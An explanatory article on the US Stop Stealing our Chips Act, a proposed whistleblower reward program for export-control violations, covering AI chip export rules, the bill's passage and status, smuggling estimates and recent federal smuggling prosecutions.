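# The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: the US Senate's whistleblower bill against AI chip smuggling

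## Chip export controls and the law the bill would amend

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act (S. 1473) on 20 May 2026, but the bill had not become law by early December. It would pay people whose information leads to fines for breaking US export controls and bar employers from retaliating against them. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses.

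The chips in the title are the data-center processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The US government restricts their sale because a military or an intelligence agency can use the same computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, lists the feared uses: better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Rivalry is another motive. An earlier rule from the same office cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

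### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which passed as part of that year's defense bill. ECRA authorizes the government to keep a list of controlled items and prohibit their export without a licence. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under ECRA and amends often. ECRA exempts those amendments from the usual advance notice and public comment, so new licence requirements can take effect immediately.

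An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Controlled items carry classification numbers. The main one for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The number and the destination often determine whether a sale needs a licence, though a particular buyer or use can also trigger the requirement. BIS then reviews the application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will refuse the licence unless the applicant makes an unusually good case, while "case-by-case review" means officials weigh each application on its facts.

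The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a Malaysian firm sells its Nvidia servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same foreign country. Both can require a US licence even when every party is foreign. The regulations also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

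Licence requirements also depend on where the buyer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence in any country. This requirement dates from November 2023. According to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), the guidance was meant to close a potential loophole for sales to Chinese subsidiaries in third countries.

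The bill would exclude people on either of two BIS lists from its whistleblower program. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a special licence, often with a presumption that BIS will refuse it. The Denied Persons List names those who have lost their export privileges, usually after a violation. Others may not supply them with items covered by the regulations, and a seller ordinarily cannot apply for permission to do so.

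A shipment is illegal if it goes without a required licence, if someone made a false declaration to get the licence or clear customs, or if the parties ignore the licence's conditions. Sending an item to a place, buyer or use other than the declared or licensed one is usually called diversion. These rules don't make it a crime to own an Nvidia chip in China. A server rack in Beijing could be there lawfully, and it often takes someone who has seen the paperwork to tell whether it is.

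### Which chips may go to China

The controls on AI chips began with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and coverage has generally widened since then. The exception is Nvidia's H200, a powerful Hopper-generation chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it under an arrangement that gives the United States something in return. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes this as a 25 percent payment to the United States.

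The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

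The rule attaches conditions:

- The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what has gone to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

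Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that such sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

Applications to export Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial. The rule does not name Blackwell, but the B200, a standard Blackwell data-center chip, scores about 36,000 with bandwidth of 8,000, well over both ceilings. A slower Blackwell chip built for China would not qualify either, because the relaxed policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

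The relaxed license review for the H200 applies only to exports from the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. Applications to ship H200s to China from a warehouse in Singapore still face a presumption of denial.

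The number of licensed chips that have reached China is hard to determine. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. But Kessler told the committee in July that "very few" had shipped, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

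This is partly because Beijing has restricted imports of the chip to reduce dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and was no longer shipping them, but she gave no reason. As of early December 2026, companies may still apply to sell H200s to China, though Nvidia, the main seller, has stopped.

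Until November, Chinese companies also had a lawful way around the ban on newer chips. They could rent time on cutting-edge Nvidia processors they were unable to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them remotely.

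The remote access rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November, closes much of that gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center anywhere if the sender knows that the center will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. This equals roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, so small rentals fall outside the rule. Because of a presidential order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI.

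Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a data center that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Centers already doing this when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of online shops and social media.

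The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed. The table shows the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a buyer in China | Case-by-case review, if the January conditions are met |
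| H200 from a third country to China | Presumption of denial |
| B200 or similar Blackwell chip to China | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip to a foreign data center serving Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence required, case-by-case review |
| Either chip to Malaysia or the four other added countries | Licence required, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies |

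### What a violation can cost

Section 1760 of ECRA provides for civil and criminal penalties. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018. The Commerce Department adjusts it for inflation and raised it to $374,474 in January 2025.

For AI chips, the maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction. That exceeds the fixed sum once a transaction is worth more than about $187,000, and a single server with eight H200s can cost more than that. For a $50 million shipment, the maximum would be $100 million, though BIS can settle for far less. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone meant to break the law.

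To impose criminal penalties, the Justice Department must prove a willful violation in court. The maximum is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. For a large chip deal, the civil fine can be many times the criminal fine. Since the bill ties its awards to fines, that difference could matter more to an informant than the prison term does.

The government has other tools that bring in less money or none. BIS can revoke a licence or ban a violator from exporting at all, which may be worse than a fine for a trading company. After a criminal conviction, a violator can lose export privileges for up to ten years. Section 1761(j) of ECRA provides for forfeiture, which lets the government keep goods its officers have seized.

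### How paying for information works

A whistleblower reward program offers people money for reporting offenses that the government would otherwise have trouble finding. Someone inside a company, or at one of its suppliers or shippers, may know that an invoice is false or that a buyer is a front. Reporting it can end that person's career, and they lose nothing by staying silent, so the reward gives them a reason to come forward. The agency promises a share of whatever it collects from the offender, normally on condition that the information is new and leads to a successful case.

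The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, runs the best-known program of this kind. Informants give the commission information, and it decides what to do with it. Some other US laws let private people sue on the government's behalf, but S. 1473 follows the commission's model.

Whistleblower rewards appeal to legislatures because the money comes out of fines, so the government pays only after a tip has led to one. But an agency has to read every tip, including the mistaken and malicious ones, and most of that work comes before any fine. Rewards are also of little use if informants expect their employers to identify them, so such programs usually have rules on confidentiality and retaliation. The bill's findings state that rewards "can significantly enhance enforcement efforts" but give no figures to support this.

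### Which violations the bill covers

Despite the bill's title, the part that would have legal force, a new section 1761A of ECRA, mentions neither chips nor AI. The bill's first finding singles out the diversion of leading-edge AI chips to "countries that are adversaries of the United States", but findings only explain why Congress is acting. The bill never names China.

The new section covers any violation of "this part or any regulation, order, license, or other authorization" issued under it. "This part" is the portion of ECRA that authorizes export controls and their enforcement. A tip about machine tools bound for Russia or aircraft parts bound for Iran would fall under the program, as would one about Nvidia servers, provided that the Export Administration Regulations control the item. The section also covers people who attempt a violation, conspire in one or cause someone else to commit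 it, which could include a broker who never handles the goods.

Because that phrase includes the word "license", the bill would also cover violations in trade that looks legal from the outside. An exporter with a valid H200 license violates it by breaking its conditions, even if the chips went to the approved buyer. The bill refers to the regulations in general, so its scope would change as they do. For example, the remote-access rule did not exist when the Senate voted. But if the bill became law as passed, an employee who knew that a data center in Johor was serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, on chips it had no license to use that way, could report the violation.

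## How the bill passed the Senate and where it stands

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 1473 on 10 April 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which oversees export controls as well as banks. The bill stayed there for 13 months, and the committee never voted on it. Rounds and Warner were still its only sponsors when the full Senate acted.

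Representatives Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 6322, on 28 November 2025. Companion bills let both chambers consider the same proposal at the same time. *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (Office of Representative Tom Kean, Jr., 2025) lists four more sponsors: John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China; Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat; Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, a party leadership post; and Josh Harder, a California Democrat.

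The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April 2026 by 43 votes to 1. The bill's action history gives only the tally, not who voted no or why. The committee passed several export control bills that day, and at least one was more divisive. The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, passed by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Members apparently found it easier to agree on paying whistleblowers than on new limits to trade.

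### Passage by unanimous consent

The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2026). It first discharged the Banking Committee, which means it took the bill from the committee without waiting for a committee vote. It then took up the bill, adopted an amendment from Senator Rounds and passed the amended bill. Senators agreed to each step by unanimous consent.

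Under unanimous consent, the Senate grants a senator's request without a vote unless another senator objects. Party leaders normally circulate these requests in advance, so a senator can stop a bill by objecting privately. Discharging the bill from the Banking Committee also required unanimous consent, so the committee's chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, could have kept it there by objecting.

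The amendment, number 5445, was "in the nature of a substitute", meaning it replaced the bill's entire text, so some descriptions of the bill are out of date. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Mark Warner two days after passage, states that whistleblowers will receive an update every 30 days. The text that passed, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026), requires one every 90 days.

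Both sponsors announced that the bill had passed "unanimously". No senator objected, but the Senate did not count votes. Any senator could easily have blocked the bill, so its passage shows that none disliked it enough to do so. This is significant because Nvidia has lobbied heavily on chip exports and senators disagree about how far to restrict trade.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, which does not show how many senators would have voted yes or how much they cared. A senator with mild doubts has little reason to hold up a colleague's bill. The Senate used the same procedure that day to pass a bill requiring a report on esophageal cancer and another renaming a trails center in Casper, Wyoming. By contrast, it confirmed a judge for the Virgin Islands in a recorded vote of 52 to 47. Unanimous consent also takes almost no floor time, so the bill's passage does not show that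 Senate leaders would have made time to debate it.

The Senate passed the bill with no committee report and no real debate, so a court or an official interpreting an unclear phrase would find little in the Congressional Record about what senators meant. According to Congress.wiki's *Daily Digest* (2026), the bill occupies pages S2424 to S2426 of the Record, and the amendment's text runs across all three.

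### Held at the desk

The House received the bill and held it at the desk; the last action in the bill's public record dates from 21 May. The Speaker usually refers a Senate bill to the committee that handles the subject. Holding it at the desk means leaving it with the House clerks, so that the leadership can bring it directly to the floor. The House often does this when one of its own committees has already approved a similar bill, as the Foreign Affairs Committee had in April. Holding the bill does not commit the leadership to a vote or set a deadline for one.

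If the House passes S. 1473 unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If the House amends it, the Senate has to agree to the changes. The House could instead pass Kean's bill, which would then need to pass the Senate. For measures with broad support, the House usually suspends its rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. A bill that won 43 of 44 votes in committee looks like a good candidate for this procedure. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

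The two chambers have been working on different texts. The House text, for example, would require the Secretary of Commerce to pay informants who qualify, while the Senate text would only allow it. For the bill to become law, the chambers must settle their differences or the House must accept the Senate's version unchanged.

The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Senate's vote would not carry over, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill and get it through both chambers.

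### The defense bill

Supporters could also attach the program to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Because it passes so regularly, members try to add measures that might never get a vote of their own, as they did with ECRA in 2018.

Each chamber writes its own version of the NDAA. Senior members then negotiate a single text, and both chambers vote on it, usually without further amendment. The negotiators can add provisions that neither version contained. The leaders of other committees have a say over provisions in their fields. For export controls, those committees are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs.

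Kean tried to get the program into the House version of the defense bill. On 18 June 2026 he submitted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the House Rules Committee. It would have added the House text as a new subtitle. The committee decides which amendments the House may consider on the floor, and members had submitted more than 1,300. The rule it published for the July debate excluded nearly every amendment that it had not listed.

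Kean's whistleblower amendment does not appear to have made that list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a floor guide to the amendments, lists most of them alphabetically by sponsor. Kean's entry there, No. 172, funds Army research on counter-drone technology. Moolenaar's two entries concern construction in the Pacific and monitoring devices on rail cars, and the whistleblower bill's four other House sponsors have none in the alphabetical part. A semiconductor amendment from Darin LaHood of Illinois did make the list, but it limits what the Pentagon may buy and does not address export enforcement. Because so many proposals were competing, exclusion would be weak evidence of what the committee thought of Kean's amendment.

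The House rejected the first rule for debating the defense bill by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June and adopted a second by 214 to 211 on 21 July, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House passed the bill the next day. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the House version included the SAVE America Act, an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. That version very probably did not include the whistleblower program.

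In the Senate, the negotiations over chips centered on three other bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from Dutch and Japanese companies, and press allies to align their own controls.
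- The Chip Security Act would require companies to check where their advanced chips are after export.

By mid-July senators planned to put all three into the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the senators in charge of the defense bill assemble. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Banks reposted, lists these three but not the whistleblower bill. The package had no clear path at that point, since Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its price and because they opposed the Iran war.

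Advocates outside Congress also had other priorities. On 17 June more than 20 national security experts and former officials asked congressional leaders to put five export control measures in the defense bill. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) lists the same three bills, a measure on remote access to chips and another on copying American AI models. The list did not include S. 1473, which had passed the Senate only four weeks earlier. Perhaps the signatories thought it needed their help less because it had no visible opponents.

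Scott endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, signaling his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the three bills needed. It also cited a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders could release the final text within days.

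As of 4 December 2026, it was therefore unclear whether the final NDAA would include the whistleblower program. Neither account of Scott's endorsement mentions the program. This is only weak evidence that negotiators left it out, since a defense bill runs to well over a thousand pages and reporters concentrate on the disputed parts, but there is no evidence that they included it either. Scott let S. 1473 leave his committee in May, so he may not mind adding the program, though that doesn't show he would ask for it in a crowded negotiation.

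Congress can also drop measures late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill, and the final version did not contain it. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China.

### Who supports the bill and why

The sponsors argue that the government doesn't hear about enough violations. Warner said they too often "go unreported and undetected" in *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). Kean's office said BIS often lacks the timely, credible information it needs to open investigations and punish offenders. Krishnamoorthi expected a strong program to "surface the facts we too often miss." On this view, export controls are failing partly because people who know about violations don't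 report them.

Rounds and Warner cited reports that smuggled chips often reach military research institutions and companies linked to China's armed forces, and that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each handled transactions worth more than $100 million. They gave this figure in the same words when they introduced the bill and again 13 months later, so it doesn't show whether smuggling grew in between. More importantly, it doesn't show that rewards would expose these networks. The sponsors cited the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program as their model, but didn't claim that anyone had tested the idea on export controls.

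Kean also hoped to deter violations. A company is more likely to check a suspicious order if any employee who sees the paperwork could earn a share of the fine. The House text includes a finding to this effect, but the Senate text does not.

Moolenaar saw the bill as part of a contest with China and called AI "the defining technology of the new Cold War". He put as much weight on shielding whistleblowers from retaliation as on paying them. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, he also welcomed the April committee vote, but praised the bills as a set. Johnson, whose district includes the headquarters of Texas Instruments, wanted to protect the supply chains of companies like it. McClain and Harder spoke more generally of preserving America's technological lead.

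The sponsors also stressed that the bill appropriates no new money. That probably helped, since legislators could support it without raising taxes or cutting other spending.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, endorsed the bill. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, argued that the United States must stop the smuggling networks if it wants to keep leading in AI. Rocco reported in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that Gastfriend urged the House to pass the bill quickly and send it to President Trump.

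### Chipmakers, Beijing and the White House

Hardly anyone appears to have opposed the bill in public. One member of the Foreign Affairs Committee voted against it, and the other objections on record concern the three bills in the defense package.

The chip industry has left S. 1473 alone, possibly because the bill would not forbid any sale that is now legal or oblige chipmakers to monitor their customers. Employees could still report their company for breaking the rules, but a trade group would find it awkward to object to that. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, did come out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called that bill's tracking requirements, which S. 1473 lacks, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*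 (2026).

At a Senate Banking hearing on 3 December, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His statement supports the sponsors' account of the smuggling but is not an endorsement of paying informants.

Beijing complained in July, after news that the three bills might go into the defense bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, rejected "negative content about China" in the legislation and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu was responding to the proposed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. The embassy's statement did not address a reward program for informants, which would not directly restrict any trade.

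The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on S. 1473. In *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from his office, Senator Mike Rounds said he looked forward to getting the bill to Trump's desk, but he did not say that Trump had agreed to sign it. Trump could veto the bill if it reached him on its own, but if it were part of the NDAA, he would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it.

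## How AI chips are smuggled to China and how cases are discovered

Most AI chip smuggling starts with an ordinary sale. A company that needs no licence buys servers containing the chips, and the servers then go to a different address from the one on the paperwork. Several people have to handle the goods, invoices or money along the way, and any of them could become an informant.

### The chain from chipmaker to final user

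Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips to companies that build them into servers. Those companies sell to cloud firms, distributors and resellers, so Nvidia may never deal with the final user. Its sales staff can still notice when a young company with no known backers orders thousands of chips, or when a customer buys more chips than its data centers could power.

Staff at the server builder know more, including the serial numbers, the declared user and the delivery address, and the compliance team can ask to see the machines. Brokers may also tell salespeople who the real customers are, but the salespeople have a reason to keep quiet because they want the sale.

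Distributors and resellers see who pays for the chips. In a Texas case, more than $50 million for the scheme was wired from China, so a bookkeeper or banker could have questioned the payments.

The next link is usually an intermediary company in Southeast Asia, which buys the servers in its own name and declares that it will use them itself. Its technicians know whether anyone ever plugged the servers in, and its accountants know where the money comes from. These employees probably know the most about a diversion, but US investigators cannot easily reach them.

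Freight forwarders, who arrange transport, and warehouse workers may notice someone removing Nvidia labels or repacking servers in plain cartons. But the shipping papers can still look right. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarizes, the shipments left with labels for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so a port clerk would have had little to question.

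Engineers at the Chinese company that installs the servers can read the serial numbers, but they are probably the least likely to report anything, since their employer wanted the chips and they could get into trouble in China for helping a foreign government.

Smugglers also combine tactics. According to *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because they underestimate how the risk grows when smugglers use several tactics together. Combining tactics also makes tips less complete, because a worker who peels off labels may not know where the boxes are going, and an accountant who does know may never have seen them.

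### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so analysts start from known cases and estimate how many remain hidden. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers linked to China could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Reporters had found many more cases by the time CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which extrapolated from them to a much higher estimate for 2024.

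Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a newer estimate in April 2026. Its unit is the "H100-equivalent", the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H200 has about the same computing power, and a newer B200 has more than twice as much.

Two other estimates use different evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the firm's own data and gives its estimate in units of electrical power.

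| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled chips | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | Value of chips smuggled through Malaysia | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | Power used by restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

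These numbers conflict less than they seem to. CNAS covered one year, while Epoch AI added up several and gave newer chips more weight. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt per chip. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million, which is within Epoch AI's range but well above its median.

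Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Documented evidence accounts for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, which is roughly the low end of its range. A little under half of the smuggling has been found if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the upper end is. Known cases can't be used to tell which is closer, because the most careful smugglers are the least likely to be caught. CNAS adds that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data.

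Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to several hundred thousand chips to China by the end of 2025. This is probably the best available estimate because it gives a range and separates documented chips from inferred ones.

Higher estimates sometimes include chips that never entered China. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. But much of that remote access was lawful until November 2026, so a whistleblower program could not have paid anyone for reporting it.

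Prosecutions have covered only a small part of the trade. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts about $974 million across four federal cases filed since November 2025. At roughly $30,000 per H100, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $20 billion, so these cases would amount to around 5 percent. More charges may follow, since prosecutors can take two years or more to bring a case.

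### The largest US cases

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Dennis reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for February 2026.

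The same operation led to charges against two other businessmen. Prosecutors allege that straw buyers, who buy goods for someone else, claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described generic computer parts. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate ECRA. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

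In a bigger case in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Servers worth at least $510 million took this route between late April and mid-May 2025.

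Prosecutors charged all three men with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027, according to EconoTimes. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, to the case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald.

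In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. According to Dennis, Lui sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and $176 million moved by wire. The three-count indictment includes conspiracy to violate ECRA, and the case has not gone to trial. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the last one left at least 21 months before the arrest.

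In a smaller case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which never completed a property deal despite its name, bought chips for China and received $3.89 million from there. It exported 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four defendants, all living in the United States.

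### What first alerted investigators

The Justice Department has not said what prompted the Gatekeeper or Super Micro investigations. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors say Yuan discussed what story might get detained equipment released, so the authorities had stopped some of it while the alleged conspirators were still at work, though it is unclear why. After Lui's arrest, the FBI thanked "private sector" partners. A supplier, bank or shipper may have reported something or only handed over records when agents asked.

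No insider is publicly known to have reported the smuggling in any of the four cases. Insiders may still have done so, since investigators have good reason not to disclose that they relied on an informant.

The company insiders in these cases are suspects. Liaw sat on Super Micro's board. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. When managers run the scheme, an employee who reports it to them may only warn the smugglers.

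Some participants have agreed to talk after getting caught. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that Hsu promised to cooperate with the authorities, and Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony on request. That helps prosecutors pursue others, but it comes too late to stop the original shipments. The bill's sponsors want people to come forward earlier, and many people may have been able to do so in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put out thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. Someone would have had to make those replicas, and others would have had to truck them in and unpack them.

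### Inspections on site

BIS officers visit foreign buyers to check that the companies are real and that controlled goods are where they should be. They may visit before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. They usually need the host government's agreement, and the buyer often knows they are coming.

The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case used advance warning of inspections to prepare for them. In August 2025, the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an audit, but prosecutors say these were nonworking replicas and the real machines had already gone to China. One auditor was away, staying with a buyer. The evening before a Commerce Department inspection due that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them between machines. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing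 as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Counting boxes and stickers could not catch this. Officers probably would have caught it if they had switched on a few machines they chose themselves, and an unannounced visit would have left less time to prepare. A warehouse worker could have told BIS that the real servers had left months earlier and where they had gone.

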